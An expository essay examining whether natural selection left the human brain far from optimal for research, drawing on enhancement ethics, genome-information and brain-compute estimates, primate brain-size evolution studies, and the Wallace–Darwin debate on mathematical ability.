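# The mismatch between what brains evolved for and what research requires

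## What does the argument from evolution's goal claim?

The human brain was shaped by natural selection, the process by which inherited traits become more or less common in a population according to their effect on survival and reproduction. People now use their brains for work their distant ancestors never attempted, such as mathematics, physics and the design of machines. Some writers on human enhancement and artificial intelligence doubt that the brain is anywhere near the best possible instrument for this work, because skill at mathematics never determined who left descendants. Others reply that ancestral environments favored a general ability to learn, which is as useful in mathematics as in hunting.

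Biologists measure success in natural selection by reproductive fitness, an organism's expected contribution of genes to later generations. The simplest measure is the number of surviving offspring an individual can expect over its lifetime. A broader measure, inclusive fitness, adds the effect of the individual's genes on the reproduction of relatives, because a gene that leads its carrier to help a sister raise her children can also spread through those children.

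Selection pressure is a trait's effect on fitness in a given environment, and it strongly affects how fast the trait spreads. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008), a chapter on human enhancement, gives an example. A mutation that raises fitness by 10 per cent takes 92 generations to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to 50 per cent. One that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent takes 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years. Selection does not favour a trait that has no effect on fitness, even if the trait later proves useful to someone.

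### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Natural selection favoured brains that raised the fitness of their owners.
2. Research ability, the capacity to produce new results in mathematics, science or engineering, contributed little to fitness in the environments where human brains evolved.
3. A process that optimises one quantity usually leaves a different quantity below its attainable maximum.
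4. Therefore a learning algorithm optimised for research could do research better than the brain does.

A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns experience into skill and knowledge. Identical twins presumably have much the same learning algorithm, but if one studies law and the other chemistry, they end up knowing different things.

Nobody in this debate disputes that selection favoured fitness. The premise about ancestral research ability is an empirical claim, and several writers hold some version of it. Bostrom and Sandberg note that hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count to five or ten and not much further. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, similarly claims that chimpanzee evolution was not primarily selecting for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. Richard Ngo quotes him in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on how abruptly AI capabilities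 might rise. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, an essay on why computers mastered formal reasoning before seeing and moving, thinks research is unlikely to have faced much direct selection.

The third premise is easier to examine in symbols. Write F(x) for the fitness that a brain of design x gives its owner, and R(x) for the research ability of the same brain. Suppose selection finds x*, the design with the highest F. Then

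R(x*) ≤ max R(x),

with equality only if the fittest design also happens to be the best researcher. This holds for any two quantities whatever, so on its own it proves very little.

If designs can vary smoothly, a small change near the peak of F reduces fitness very little, because the loss grows only with the square of the change. R generally doesn't peak at the same design, so some small changes raise it in direct proportion to their size. So some gain in research ability is nearly always possible with a tiny loss of fitness. How large the total gain can be depends on how closely R and F are correlated across possible designs. If they rise and fall together, the best brain for fitness is almost the best brain for research, and the conclusion is true but unimportant.

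The opposing view assumes that selection favored general learning, meaning learning that works across many kinds of problem, including kinds the learner's ancestors never met. Someone who believes this can grant that selection did not favor research ability as such and still expect the evolved brain to be good at research. The two sides disagree about how closely F and R are related.

In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, an updated version of the enhancement chapter, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) write that they would not be surprised if fairly minor neurological changes greatly improved people's formal mathematics, because there has been little selection for it specifically, as opposed to "more general learning capabilities that can also be applied in these domains". They suggest that better symbol manipulation might leave less cortex for smell, motor planning, navigation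 by landmarks or the detection of moving objects. This illustrates how F and R could diverge, since a forager needs landmarks more than algebra, but the chapter contains no measurement of how much a given area of cortex would improve mathematical ability.

### Why an evolved trait may be open to improvement

Bostrom and Sandberg, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, start from scepticism about human enhancement, because the human body is intricate and poorly understood and attempts to improve it often go wrong. They ask why, if a proposed change would be an improvement, people have not already evolved that way. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge and identify three kinds of answer to it.

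One mismatch comes from changed trade-offs. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass and uses about 20 per cent of its energy. When food was scarce, a brain that used more energy could have been a net disadvantage. It may be a net advantage where food is plentiful, but the body has not adapted to that change.

The argument from evolution's goal is value discordance applied to research. Value discordance is a difference between the standard by which natural selection sorted organisms and the standard by which people judge them.

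The remaining answer is evolutionary restrictions. Selection cannot build with some materials, such as silicon chips. It also gets stuck on designs that every small change would make worse, and it often has not had time to spread a useful gene.

Unlike changed trade-offs and restrictions, value discordance requires no failure on evolution's part. Bostrom and Sandberg say that it would apply even to the best survival and reproduction machine imaginable. They compare the human enhancer to a mediocre technician who could never design a car but could convert a new BMW into a crude device for collecting rain. The technician succeeds because BMW's engineers were not trying to collect rain. In the symbols used above, changed trade-offs matter because F depends on an environment that has since changed. Restrictions matter because selection never reached x*, or because better designs lay outside the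 set it could produce. Value discordance remains even when selection has reached exactly x* and the environment has stayed the same, so the excellence of the eye or the immune system does not refute it.

Their example is mathematical ability. They ask the reader to suppose that neither changed trade-offs nor restrictions explain why people do not have more of it. Greater mathematical ability might then have lowered fitness in the Pleistocene, and might lower it today, yet still be good for the person who has it.

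In practice the categories overlap. The same chapter lists numeracy and literacy under changed trade-offs, because modern life demands much more of both. But the change of environment does not remove the discordance. According to a footnote in the chapter, higher intelligence test scores are associated with higher income in Western societies, but with lower fertility in many modern societies. Paying people for abstract thought therefore does not mean that selection favors it, and Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that this may be a case of value discordance.

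They also warn that if selection could have produced more mathematical ability and did not, the extra ability would probably have reduced fitness. Anyone who cannot think of a plausible reason why should suspect an effect they have not understood, possibly a serious medical one. This is a strong reason for care with a drug or a genetic change in a living person. It applies less to a learning algorithm running on a computer, which does not have to avoid predators or feed children.

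The argument is weaker in another respect when applied to computers instead of people. The technician starts with a BMW, and a person who enhances a human brain likewise keeps everything evolution has already put there. This is why Bostrom and Sandberg can say that the enhancer need not match evolution's skill. A person who writes a learning algorithm from scratch has no such starting point. Value discordance gives a reason to think that better designs for research exist, but much less reason to think that engineers will find them.

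There is also a dispute over whether a mistaken goal and a poor search are separate faults. Science and technology have greatly increased the human population, so one could say that selection was aiming at fitness but pursued it badly, because it missed the most valuable skill available. Christiano acknowledged this reading. Selection cannot favor a skill because it will matter to a great-grandchild, and it acts on individuals, who gain very little from passing knowledge on, even where the group gains enormously. In the discussion below *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo treats the two descriptions as roughly equivalent. Rohin, a commenter, objects that evolution "wasn't trying, not that it was dumb", and would rather avoid both terms and speak only of what was and was not selected for.

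Rohin's version better fits how natural selection works. Selection acts through differences in reproduction among individuals alive at the same time. A talent that would feed millions of people ten thousand years later doesn't help anyone reproduce when it first appears, so even flawless selection wouldn't favor it.

### The genome and the brain it builds

Selection changed which genomes were common, not what any particular person knows. A genome directs the growth of a brain, which then learns from one lifetime of experience. Most of what it learns is lost at death, except what other people have picked up through teaching and imitation. Erdil, a former researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, describes evolution in machine learning terms as a search over ways to design and train a neural network, with the training itself happening within each lifetime.

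He supports this mainly with an argument from information. The brain has about 100 billion neurons and about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between them. If recording the strength of one synapse takes 8 bits, recording all of them takes 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries at most 2 bits, for a maximum of 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. That is about one bit for every 17,000 synapses, even if the whole genome were used to specify the brain.

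Erdil's figure for the genome is smaller, 400 megabytes, and he notes that humans share a significant portion of it with plants, which have no nervous system. He also mentions 4 megabytes, the size of one person's genome after compression that exploits the DNA all humans share. This measures how much people differ from one another, so it doesn't limit what a genome can specify about brains in general. The argument doesn't need the 4-megabyte figure, because 100 terabytes is more than 100,000 times as large as even 750 megabytes.

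The genome therefore cannot contain a list of connection strengths. Erdil concludes that it can fix only higher-level features, such as the brain's architecture, its training procedure and some basic instincts. This seems right, but the genome can still specify a lot. A short instruction can produce a very large structure if the structure is regular, as when one wiring rule applies to thousands of similar patches of tissue. The genome's hundreds of megabytes also leave plenty of room for priors, which are built-in expectations that make some things easier to learn than others, such as a readiness to treat certain shapes as faces or certain sounds as speech.

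Neither side, then, needs to assume that evolution built calculus into the brain or kept it out. They disagree about the brain's learning algorithm and its priors. If the genome encodes few priors and the algorithm works the same way on any subject, the premise that selection favored general learning looks strong. The mismatch looks more serious if the genome encodes many priors suited to kin, food and rivals. The number of base pairs in the genome cannot settle which is true.

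The mismatch could also lie in how the brain learns, independently of what it expects of the world. Bostrom and Sandberg's remarks on attention are an example. A forager had to notice predators and enemies at the edge of vision and had little use for concentrating on one thing and ignoring everything else, which a student of mathematics needs to do for hours. An attention system that suited the forager would slow the student down in every subject that offers little to the senses, whatever the brain's priors about number.

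### How much computation a lifetime of learning takes

The same picture of the brain yields an estimate of what its learning costs. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one elementary piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Erdil assumes that each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and that each firing does about as much work as one step of multiplying and adding in an artificial network. Then

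10¹⁴ synapses × 1 to 100 firings per second ≈ 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second,

which is similar to the raw speed of an H100, a chip that Nvidia sells for AI work. A person lives for roughly 10⁹ seconds before the age of 30, so

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

The hundredfold range comes entirely from uncertainty about firing rates. Converting synapse firings to arithmetic operations adds more uncertainty, and Erdil says the two are not exactly equivalent. The total also covers everything a person has learned by 30, including how to see, walk and talk, so training in research accounts for only part of it. It includes the computation needed to run the brain's learning algorithm once, but not the hundreds of millions of years of selection that produced the algorithm.

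### Range, performance and efficiency

The conclusion that an algorithm could "do research better than the brain" is ambiguous, and people often treat evidence about one reading as if it settled another. "Better" could mean that the algorithm can learn a wider range of things, that it performs at a higher level (proving harder theorems, or getting fewer proofs wrong), or that it learns more efficiently. Efficiency can mean sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, or training efficiency, which is how little computation it needs.

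These can differ widely. Erdil observed in December 2024 that the leading AI systems used more computation and far more data than a brain but were still not superhuman overall. He inferred that the brain must have better algorithms for at least some tasks. Yet many of the same systems could read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer complex questions about them, which no person can do. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, similarly forecasts that when AI first matches humans at AI research, it will think faster and run in more copies but generalise less well and be less sample-efficient.

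A machine could prove better theorems than any living mathematician without having a better learning algorithm than the brain's, because it might have had a thousand times the practice. People's ability to learn calculus is evidence about the range of things the brain can learn, but not about whether another algorithm could learn calculus from a tenth of the exercises.

The argument from evolution's goal bears most directly on efficiency, because selection acted on the learning algorithm and its priors. Headroom is how much better than the present or human level a learning algorithm could become before it meets a limit. Researchers usually measure it in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. On Erdil's estimate of how much compute the brain uses, an algorithm with one OOM more training efficiency than the brain would need 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP to reach the skill of a 30-year-old researcher,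 and an algorithm with two OOMs more would need 10²¹ to 10²³.

The premises imply that research ability can exceed the human level, but not by how much. Someone who thinks selection for fitness favored general learning may also expect room for improvement, but would have to argue for it from the limits of evolution's search or materials, because on that view selecting for fitness did little to limit research ability.

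## What were human brains selected to do?

How well the brain suits research depends partly on which problems our ancestors had to solve to survive. If they survived mainly by managing allies and rivals, the brain's learning algorithm and priors may be better suited to dealing with people than with equations. The overlap with research would be larger if they survived by finding hidden food, making tools or learning what their neighbours knew. Biologists and anthropologists have studied this mostly through brain size, because it can be estimated from fossil skulls and the brain's learning algorithm cannot.

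A mouse lemur's brain weighs less than 2 grams, a chimpanzee's up to 450 and a human's 1,300 to 1,400. Brain size has tripled in the four million years since the australopithecines, small-brained early relatives of modern humans, and is now almost six times the size expected for a placental mammal as large as a human. But McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, points out that fast brain growth seems to delay the growth of children's bodies, which leaves them small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer.

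Human brains must have provided some benefit that outweighed their disadvantages. Ecological accounts emphasise problems in the non-social environment, such as finding and processing food. Social accounts emphasise cooperation, manipulation and forming coalitions, and cultural accounts emphasise teaching and learning from others.

### Group size and diet across primates

The best-known evidence for a social account comes from the psychologist Robin Dunbar. In 1992 he plotted the average group size of primate species against their neocortex ratio, which is the size of the neocortex (a region involved in learning and memory) divided by the size of the rest of the brain. Species that lived in larger groups had higher ratios. The share of fruit in a species' diet was not related to its ratio.

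Dunbar's explanation is that animals in a group must coordinate their movements and defuse conflicts that arise when they feed in the same place, and that keeping track of so many relationships requires neocortex. He extended the fitted line to the human neocortex and estimated that human groups are limited to about 150 people. According to *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed* (2021), several later studies replicated the primate correlation, some only for females, while others found no significant relation. Most of them used the same brain data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

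Food still matters in the social account. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, describe the hypothesis as having two steps: primates solve an ecological problem by living in a cohesive group, and they need a big brain to keep the group together.

The evidence for claims like these comes from regressions across species. In simplified form, a researcher fits

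log(brain size) = a + b × log(body size) + c × diet + d × log(group size) + error,

with one data point for each species. If diet is 1 for fruit-eaters and 0 for leaf-eaters, then c measures how much larger a fruit-eater's brain is than that of a leaf-eater with the same body size and group size. The coefficient d does the same job for group size.

Shared ancestry complicates the calculation. Suppose ten species inherited both a leaf-eating diet and a small brain from one ancestor. An ordinary regression would count them as ten separate pieces of evidence that the two traits go together, although the traits may have come together only once. A phylogenetic regression uses the species' family tree to estimate how similar their errors should be, and it gives close relatives less independent weight. The result depends on the tree as well as on the species included and the brain measurements used.

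Two studies of primate brain size conflicted because they included different species. One found the largest brains in monogamous primates, and the other found them in species where both sexes have several partners. Researchers presented both findings as support for the social account. Alex DeCasien, then a doctoral student at New York University, noticed the difference in species. Earlier studies had used at most 43 species, she told Smithsonian Magazine in *What really made primate brains so big*, while her team had brain data for more than 140. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) used this larger sample and found that body size and diet predicted brain size, while mating system and group size did not.

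DeCasien's *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* offers two reasons why fruit-eaters might have larger brains than leaf-eaters. Fruit is clumped in time and space and often has a protective skin, so finding and opening it may take more thought. It is also richer food, which could help supply the energy a large brain needs. Either reason would produce a positive association between fruit-eating and brain size. If the first is right, foraging selected for intelligence. If only the second is right, a better diet relaxed an energy limit, and larger brains could have been selected for any benefit, including social skill.

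Later analyses again linked primate brain size to sociality, as well as to diet. In *Why big brains?*, Chambers and colleagues (2021) found that all their best-fitting primate models included diet, but they also found a link between whole-brain volume and two measures of sociality. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) put their conclusion in their title, *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*.

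Some of the disagreement probably arises because studies measure different things. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, compared 44 published analyses. Sociality was consistently associated with absolute brain volume, neocortex size and neocortex ratio, while diet was associated with brain size relative to body size. Results also depend on which part of the brain is measured. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) tested 11 variables and found that daily travel distance, a rough measure of how hard foraging is, predicted the size of the whole brain and of two regions used in planning and control, the frontal pole and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Population density, a rough measure of social demands, predicted the size of the frontal pole about as strongly as distance did, but it was a much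 weaker predictor for the whole brain and not a significant one for the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

Diet predicts relative brain size more reliably than group size does, but group size better predicts the size of the neocortex, so the 2017 result does not refute the social account. Neither finding establishes the direction of causation, since large groups might favour large brains or large brains might make large groups possible.

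These results are also hard to apply to people. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) examines the fossil record of hominins, the human branch of the primate tree, and finds that brains grew mainly within individual species over time. A regression with one point per species cannot detect this growth.

Testing animals' skills avoids using brain size as a stand-in for intelligence. MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, gave two cognitive tasks to 96 animals from six primate species. Animals from species with larger groups did better on the social task but not on the nonsocial one. If this holds more widely, social life selects for social skill but does little for general reasoning, which would support the mismatch argument. But group size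 varied only between species, so the comparison effectively has only six data points.

### A brain on an energy budget

*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) calculates how large a brain would evolve if individuals faced a given mixture of problems and had to supply the known amount of energy needed to grow and run a brain.

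Their model follows a female from birth. Her energy budget rises with her body mass and with her success at getting food. She first pays for the upkeep of the tissue she already has, and the remainder goes into growth. Her genes divide this growth budget among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body, so that at each age

growth of a tissue = its share of the growth budget ÷ energy cost of making a kilogram of it.

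Some of the brain's energy pays for learning skills and remembering them. Skill improves her chance of success at a challenge, which is

competence ÷ (competence + difficulty).

Challenges come in four types. A female faces ecological challenges alone against nature, and cooperative ones with a partner against nature. She may also compete against one other individual, or with a partner against another pair. Difficulty is fixed in the first two types, but in competition it depends on the rivals' skill, so it rises as everyone improves. The program then finds a growth strategy that no rare mutant could beat in expected lifetime number of offspring.

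González-Forero and Gardner tried every mixture of the four types of challenge while holding the other parameters fixed. The best match to modern humans came from about 60 per cent ecological challenges, 30 per cent cooperative, 10 per cent competition between groups and almost no competition between individuals. This mixture produced an adult female brain of 1.28 kilograms, compared with an observed 1.31.

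The percentages describe the mixture of problems under which a human-sized brain evolves in the model, not how much of the brain's growth each type caused. Cooperation makes brains smaller in the model because an individual can rely on her partner's skill instead of developing her own. Ecological challenges alone produce a brain about the size of a Neanderthal's, which was larger than a modern human's, and adding cooperative challenges reduces the predicted size to that of a modern human.

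Competition between individuals also fails as an explanation. It can enlarge the brain, but it leaves the body too small because rivals' gains keep making food harder to extract. If competition is frequent enough, growing a brain or a body no longer benefits individuals, and they evolve to breed early instead.

In the model, human-sized brains also evolve only if the benefit of learning declines slowly. Each further skill adds less to a person's success at getting food than the one before, but a young person who already knows a lot must still gain from knowing more. Culture could slow this decline, because skilled people can keep learning from others. McElreath considers the connection speculative, since the model doesn't include culture as such.

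Two modelling choices limit what we can conclude from the result. Nine parameters, including the energy cost of memory, have no firm measured value. González-Forero and Gardner chose values within a reasonable range that reproduced human growth when every challenge was ecological, which favoured the ecological account from the start. They also assumed that skills are domain-general, meaning that the same skill is equally useful for foraging alone and for outwitting a rival. The model therefore cannot be evidence that selection favoured general skills over specialised ones.

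### What "selected for" means when traits are correlated

The 2018 calculation found only the end point of evolution. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, put the same model into a framework that also follows the path to that end point. In the model, adult brain size rose from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms without direct selection for brain size at any point.

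In this model survival is constant, and fertility depends only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. Brain size changes according to

change in brain size = m × sum over ages of (genetic covariance of brain size with follicle count × effect of follicle count on fitness),

where m reflects the supply of mutations. Genetic covariance is the unscaled form of genetic correlation, the degree to which the same genetic differences affect two traits. If it were zero at every age, the brain would not evolve at all, however strongly selection favoured fertility.

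The correlation arises as a girl grows up. Genes that put more energy into her brain leave less for other tissue at first, but the skills she learns eventually bring in more food, which can support more follicles. A challenging environment and lasting returns to learning strengthen the correlation, and the brain expands.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, call human brain size a by-product of selection for fertility. This conclusion depends on a distinction between direct and total selection, and does not imply that intelligence was an accident. Direct selection on a trait is its effect on fitness with all other traits held fixed, while total selection also includes its effects through other traits. Once follicle count is fixed, a larger brain has no further benefit in this model, because it raises fitness only through food, which in turn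 increases fertility. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge that the absence of direct selection on brain size follows necessarily from how the model defines survival and fertility.

Total selection is the relevant kind for the argument from evolution's goal, because the fitness function F(x) already includes every way the brain affects reproduction. In the model, total selection mostly favoured larger brains early in the expansion and turned slightly against them near the end. Larger brains still spread because they helped their owners get food.

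The 2024 result shows that how much a trait increased is a poor guide to how strongly selection directly favoured it. Changing how individuals develop was enough to produce the brain sizes of seven hominin species, with no change in what selection acted on directly. An ability useful in research could likewise have increased because selection favoured something else that the same genes affected.

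González-Forero and Gómez-Robles also compared the model with fossils. If each step takes 11,500 years, the simulated line leading to modern humans takes about 2.8 million years to grow from the brain size of *Homo habilis*, an early member of the human genus, which fits the record fairly well. Other lines fit badly. *Homo heidelbergensis* reaches its final brain size within about 1.1 million years of the start, much sooner than the fossils suggest, and the simulated *Homo habilis* brain swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before settling. The two researchers call this a qualitative test of a single model and consider its answer relatively uncertain. A run now takes minutes instead of days, so systematically comparing rival models has become practical.

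### Learning from other people

On the cultural account, a large brain is most valuable for learning skills that others have already worked out. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) modelled this idea mathematically and on a computer in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. One of them, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, had earlier argued for it in *The Secret of Our Success*. The account allows for a runaway process in which better learners preserve more knowledge, and having more knowledge to learn makes it more useful to be a good learner. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* (2021) treats cultural learning as one of two main candidate explanations for such fast and biologically demanding brain growth. The other is an arms race in social manipulation.

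In 2007, in the best-known experiment on the subject, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to two-and-a-half-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, the children performed very similarly to the chimpanzees, whose average age was ten, on problems about the physical world, but did better than both ape species on social problems. Herrmann and colleagues proposed that people have specialised social skills, which let them acquire the knowledge of their group. They concluded that the results did not support the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence.

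The early human advantage appeared with people and not with objects, which gives the mismatch argument some support. But a toddler who matches a ten-year-old chimpanzee on tasks with objects has had about a quarter of the experience, so humans might also learn faster about the physical world. The comparison cannot measure sample efficiency, though, because the two species mature at different rates.

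The social advantage need not be an inherited skill, either. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, discusses a proposal by Kliesch that it originates in infancy. On this account, human babies spend their first year watching their caregivers because, unlike young chimpanzees, they cannot move about and explore alone, and the habit of learning from others persists. The gap may also be narrower than the 2007 tests suggest. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (2020) describes later experiments in which chimpanzees looked towards where another individual falsely believed an object was.

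Selection for learning from others might still improve learning in general, because both use attention, memory and self-control. To test this, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran and Bornean orangutans in zoos, where the two species live in similar conditions. The Sumatrans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the Borneans, showed more self-restraint and explored more cautiously. This would be expected if selection for social learning had made the Sumatrans better at learning alone. With only two species, though, any other inherited difference between them could explain the result.

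If Forss and colleagues are right, the cultural account supports the opposing view more than it supports the mismatch argument. Research depends heavily on learning from others, and selection for that ability would also have made people better at working things out for themselves.

### From brain size to research ability

None of these accounts measures how good the brain's learning algorithm is. In the González-Forero models, adult skill is proportional to brain mass:

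adult skill = share of brain energy spent on skills × (upkeep of a kilogram of brain ÷ upkeep of a terabyte of memory) × brain mass.

With the 2024 values, a kilogram of brain uses 313 megajoules a year, and half of the brain's energy goes to skills. Keeping a terabyte of skill in memory takes 50 megajoules a year, so a brain of 1.28 kilograms holds about 4 terabytes. Learning a terabyte always takes 250 megajoules. Genes in the model can change how much brain an individual grows, but not how much the brain learns from a given amount of energy. The model therefore cannot show whether selection improved the learning algorithm, or how much room for improvement it left.

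González-Forero and Gómez-Robles justify their interest in brain size partly by comparing brains to artificial neural networks, which perform better with more parameters when the architecture stays the same. Adding neurons to an unchanged design is different from improving the design, and a fossil skull records only the increase in size.

The accounts do help answer the narrower question of how far ancestral problems resembled research. According to TheScienceBreaker, a site that publishes research summaries, DeCasien and colleagues thought that technological intelligence might have come first in human evolution. Hunting and cooking meat and seafood require technology, and the brain changes that made it possible could later have supported complex social skills. A toolmaker has to choose a material, plan a sequence of steps and correct mistakes, as an engineer does. A tracker infers from a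 few marks where an animal went and how long ago, which is reasoning from evidence to an unseen cause. Such skills are central to the idea of a "cognitive niche", in which people survive by reasoning about how things work. John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed the idea in 1987, and the psychologist Steven Pinker later developed it.

If selection favoured these skills, the premise that research ability contributed little to fitness is too strong for engineering and experimental science, though it remains more plausible for formal mathematics. A tracker soon learns whether the animal is there, and a toolmaker soon learns whether the edge cuts. A mathematician may work for years on symbols that don't refer to anything visible before learning whether an approach was sound. None of the accounts of brain evolution described here includes a problem like this.

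## Why can people do mathematics and science that no ancestor needed?

People's ability to learn formal mathematics is puzzling if no ancestor's survival depended on it. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, thought selection could not explain the ability. He published his first objections in April 1869, at the end of an anonymous review, *Sir Charles Lyell on Geological Climates and the Origin of Species*, and developed them the next year in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*.

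Wallace began from a principle that biologists still accept, that selection makes an organism only as good as it needs to be to survive against its rivals and cannot prepare an organ for future use. Comparing skulls, he put the average brain of the peoples he called savages at 26 and that of "civilized man" at 32, on a scale where an ape's was 10. Yet he believed that some of these peoples counted only to three or five, and he guessed that a good mathematician surpassed them by more than a thousand to one. He therefore called their brain "an instrument beyond the needs of its possessor". He could see no early use for the abstract notions of form and number on which geometry and arithmetic depend. He concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution as a breeder guides cattle, though he added that the difficulties would remain even if this explanation was wrong.

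Darwin wrote to Wallace on 14 April 1869 that he differed "grievously" from him and saw no need for an additional cause. He gave a fuller answer in *The Descent of Man* (1871), attributing early weapons, tools and traps to observation, memory, curiosity, imagination and reason. Selection could favour those powers if they helped people to live.

Several of Wallace's premises were wrong. He treated brain size as perhaps the most important measure of intellect, but in modern humans it is only weakly related to intelligence. *The Obstetrical Dilemma* (Nelson, 2016) cites a pooled correlation of 0.24, so brain size accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in intelligence. Wallace also inferred people's needs from what they had learned to do. How far someone counts depends largely on whether anyone around them has a use for large numbers, and is weak evidence about the brain's learning algorithm.

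Wallace also assumed that an ability can be no broader than the uses that favoured it. Without this assumption, mathematical ability could be a by-product of abilities favoured for other uses. Nelson's modern version of the puzzle is that skill at algebra or the piano gave our ancestors no reproductive advantage. Nelson applies the term exaptation, which Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined for a trait now useful for something other than what selection favoured it for. Calling mathematical ability an exaptation does not explain it. A full explanation has to identify what the brain could already do and how well that suits mathematics.

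### Extending practical reasoning by analogy

Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which has usually evolved some defence. Steven Pinker (2010) argues in *The Cognitive Niche* that people overcome these defences by reasoning about causes and by cooperating. Prey need many generations to evolve a response to a trap that a hunter can invent in an afternoon.

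Pinker's example is armadillo hunting among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, which the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects found nowhere else. They burn old termite nest because it burns slowly and gives off heavy smoke, and they seal the other exits where smoke escapes. On one hunt, after the hunters had dug several holes and missed the animal, a man pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it while his companions listened at the surface for the knot. He then laid the same length of vine along the ground to show where to dig, and they found the armadillo at the first attempt. Measuring with the vine was applied geometry, and that alone counts against Wallace's view that such peoples hunted with no more ingenuity than jaguars or wolves.

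Pinker argues that this kind of reasoning relies on intuitive theories, which are built-in ways of understanding objects, places, living things and other minds. People apply these theories to abstract subjects through what he calls metaphorical abstraction. For example, English speakers use the same words to say that a messenger goes from Paris to Istanbul, a light goes from green to red and a meeting goes from three to four o'clock. They also use "force" both for forcing a door to open and for forcing a person to leave.

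These parallels matter for science because the same inferences are valid in both domains. An object that moves from X to Y is now at Y and no longer at X, just as a book that Michael gives Lisa now belongs to her and no longer to him. Position in space therefore behaves like the value of a variable. Force behaves like causation, since one can ask of either what would have happened without it. Language also lets people combine ideas in a vast number of ways. With about ten possible words at each position, there are about 10²⁰ twenty-word sentences. A mind that can treat quantities as positions and causes as forces, and can nest such ideas inside one another, has much of what a scientific theory requires.

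Pinker offers evidence that the metaphors are not just phrases that some inventive speaker coined and everyone since has memorised. Children make errors that they cannot have copied from adults, such as asking to have some reading "behind" dinner. In several experiments, spatial reasoning interfered with people's thoughts about time and possession, which suggests that these kinds of thinking have something in common. None of this evidence measures how efficiently people learn by analogy.

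In *Mathematics is Physics*, an essay on why mathematics works so well in physics, Matthew Leifer (2015) suggests how far the process could go. He supposes that people first noticed that collections of sheep, rocks and apples behave alike, and replaced many separate comparisons with one theory of number. Later mathematicians did the same with their own theories. Category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, grew out of similarities among three existing fields. Leifer calls his account of number a just-so story, so it is not historical evidence. If he is broadly right, though, the mathematics we know is the part that human brains could reach by analogy from physical experience. Our success at it is then weak evidence of how we would compare with a differently built learner on the mathematics we have not reached.

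Pinker thinks abstract reasoning is difficult. In most times and places, he writes, people have had number words only for "one", "two" and "many", and have estimated larger amounts. People who haven't studied physics think about motion in a way that is closer to the medieval theory of impetus than to Newton's mechanics, and biology students have to give up the idea that each species has a fixed essence. His account therefore predicts that people can learn many kinds of mathematics and science, but that they learn slowly and struggle most where a science contradicts an intuitive theory.

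It also implies that many genes affecting intelligence, language and cooperation should show signs of selection in the human line, because selection would have favoured these traits over a long period. Pinker cites *ASPM*, a gene whose mutations can cause an abnormally small brain. Nelson is sceptical of such evidence because genes can also change quickly when selection against mutations relaxes. He also cites a study that found no detectable association between *ASPM* and intelligence. Even a clear genetic signal would show only that selection favoured these general abilities, not how well they transfer to mathematics.

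### New skills in old circuits

In 2007 the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed a more specific mechanism, neuronal recycling. Writing and arithmetic are too recent for evolution to have built brain areas for them, so a learner must fit each new skill into a part of the cortex that evolved for something similar and is flexible enough to change. The older organisation never disappears completely, so it limits the new skill. The hypothesis predicts that a cultural skill will occupy much the same place in everyone's brain, that it will be easier to learn the closer it is to the area's original function, and that learning it may slightly weaken the older ability. In reading, the best-studied case, part of the left visual cortex responds more to letters and less to faces as people become literate.

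In a lecture course at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2017) applied the idea to advanced mathematics, which he thinks recycles brain areas involved in time, number and space. The main evidence comes from *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians* (Amalric and Dehaene, 2016). The researchers scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 humanities specialists of equal academic standing with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Participants heard 72 mathematical statements from analysis, algebra, topology and geometry, and 18 statements about nature and history. After each statement, they had four seconds to decide whether it was true, false or meaningless.

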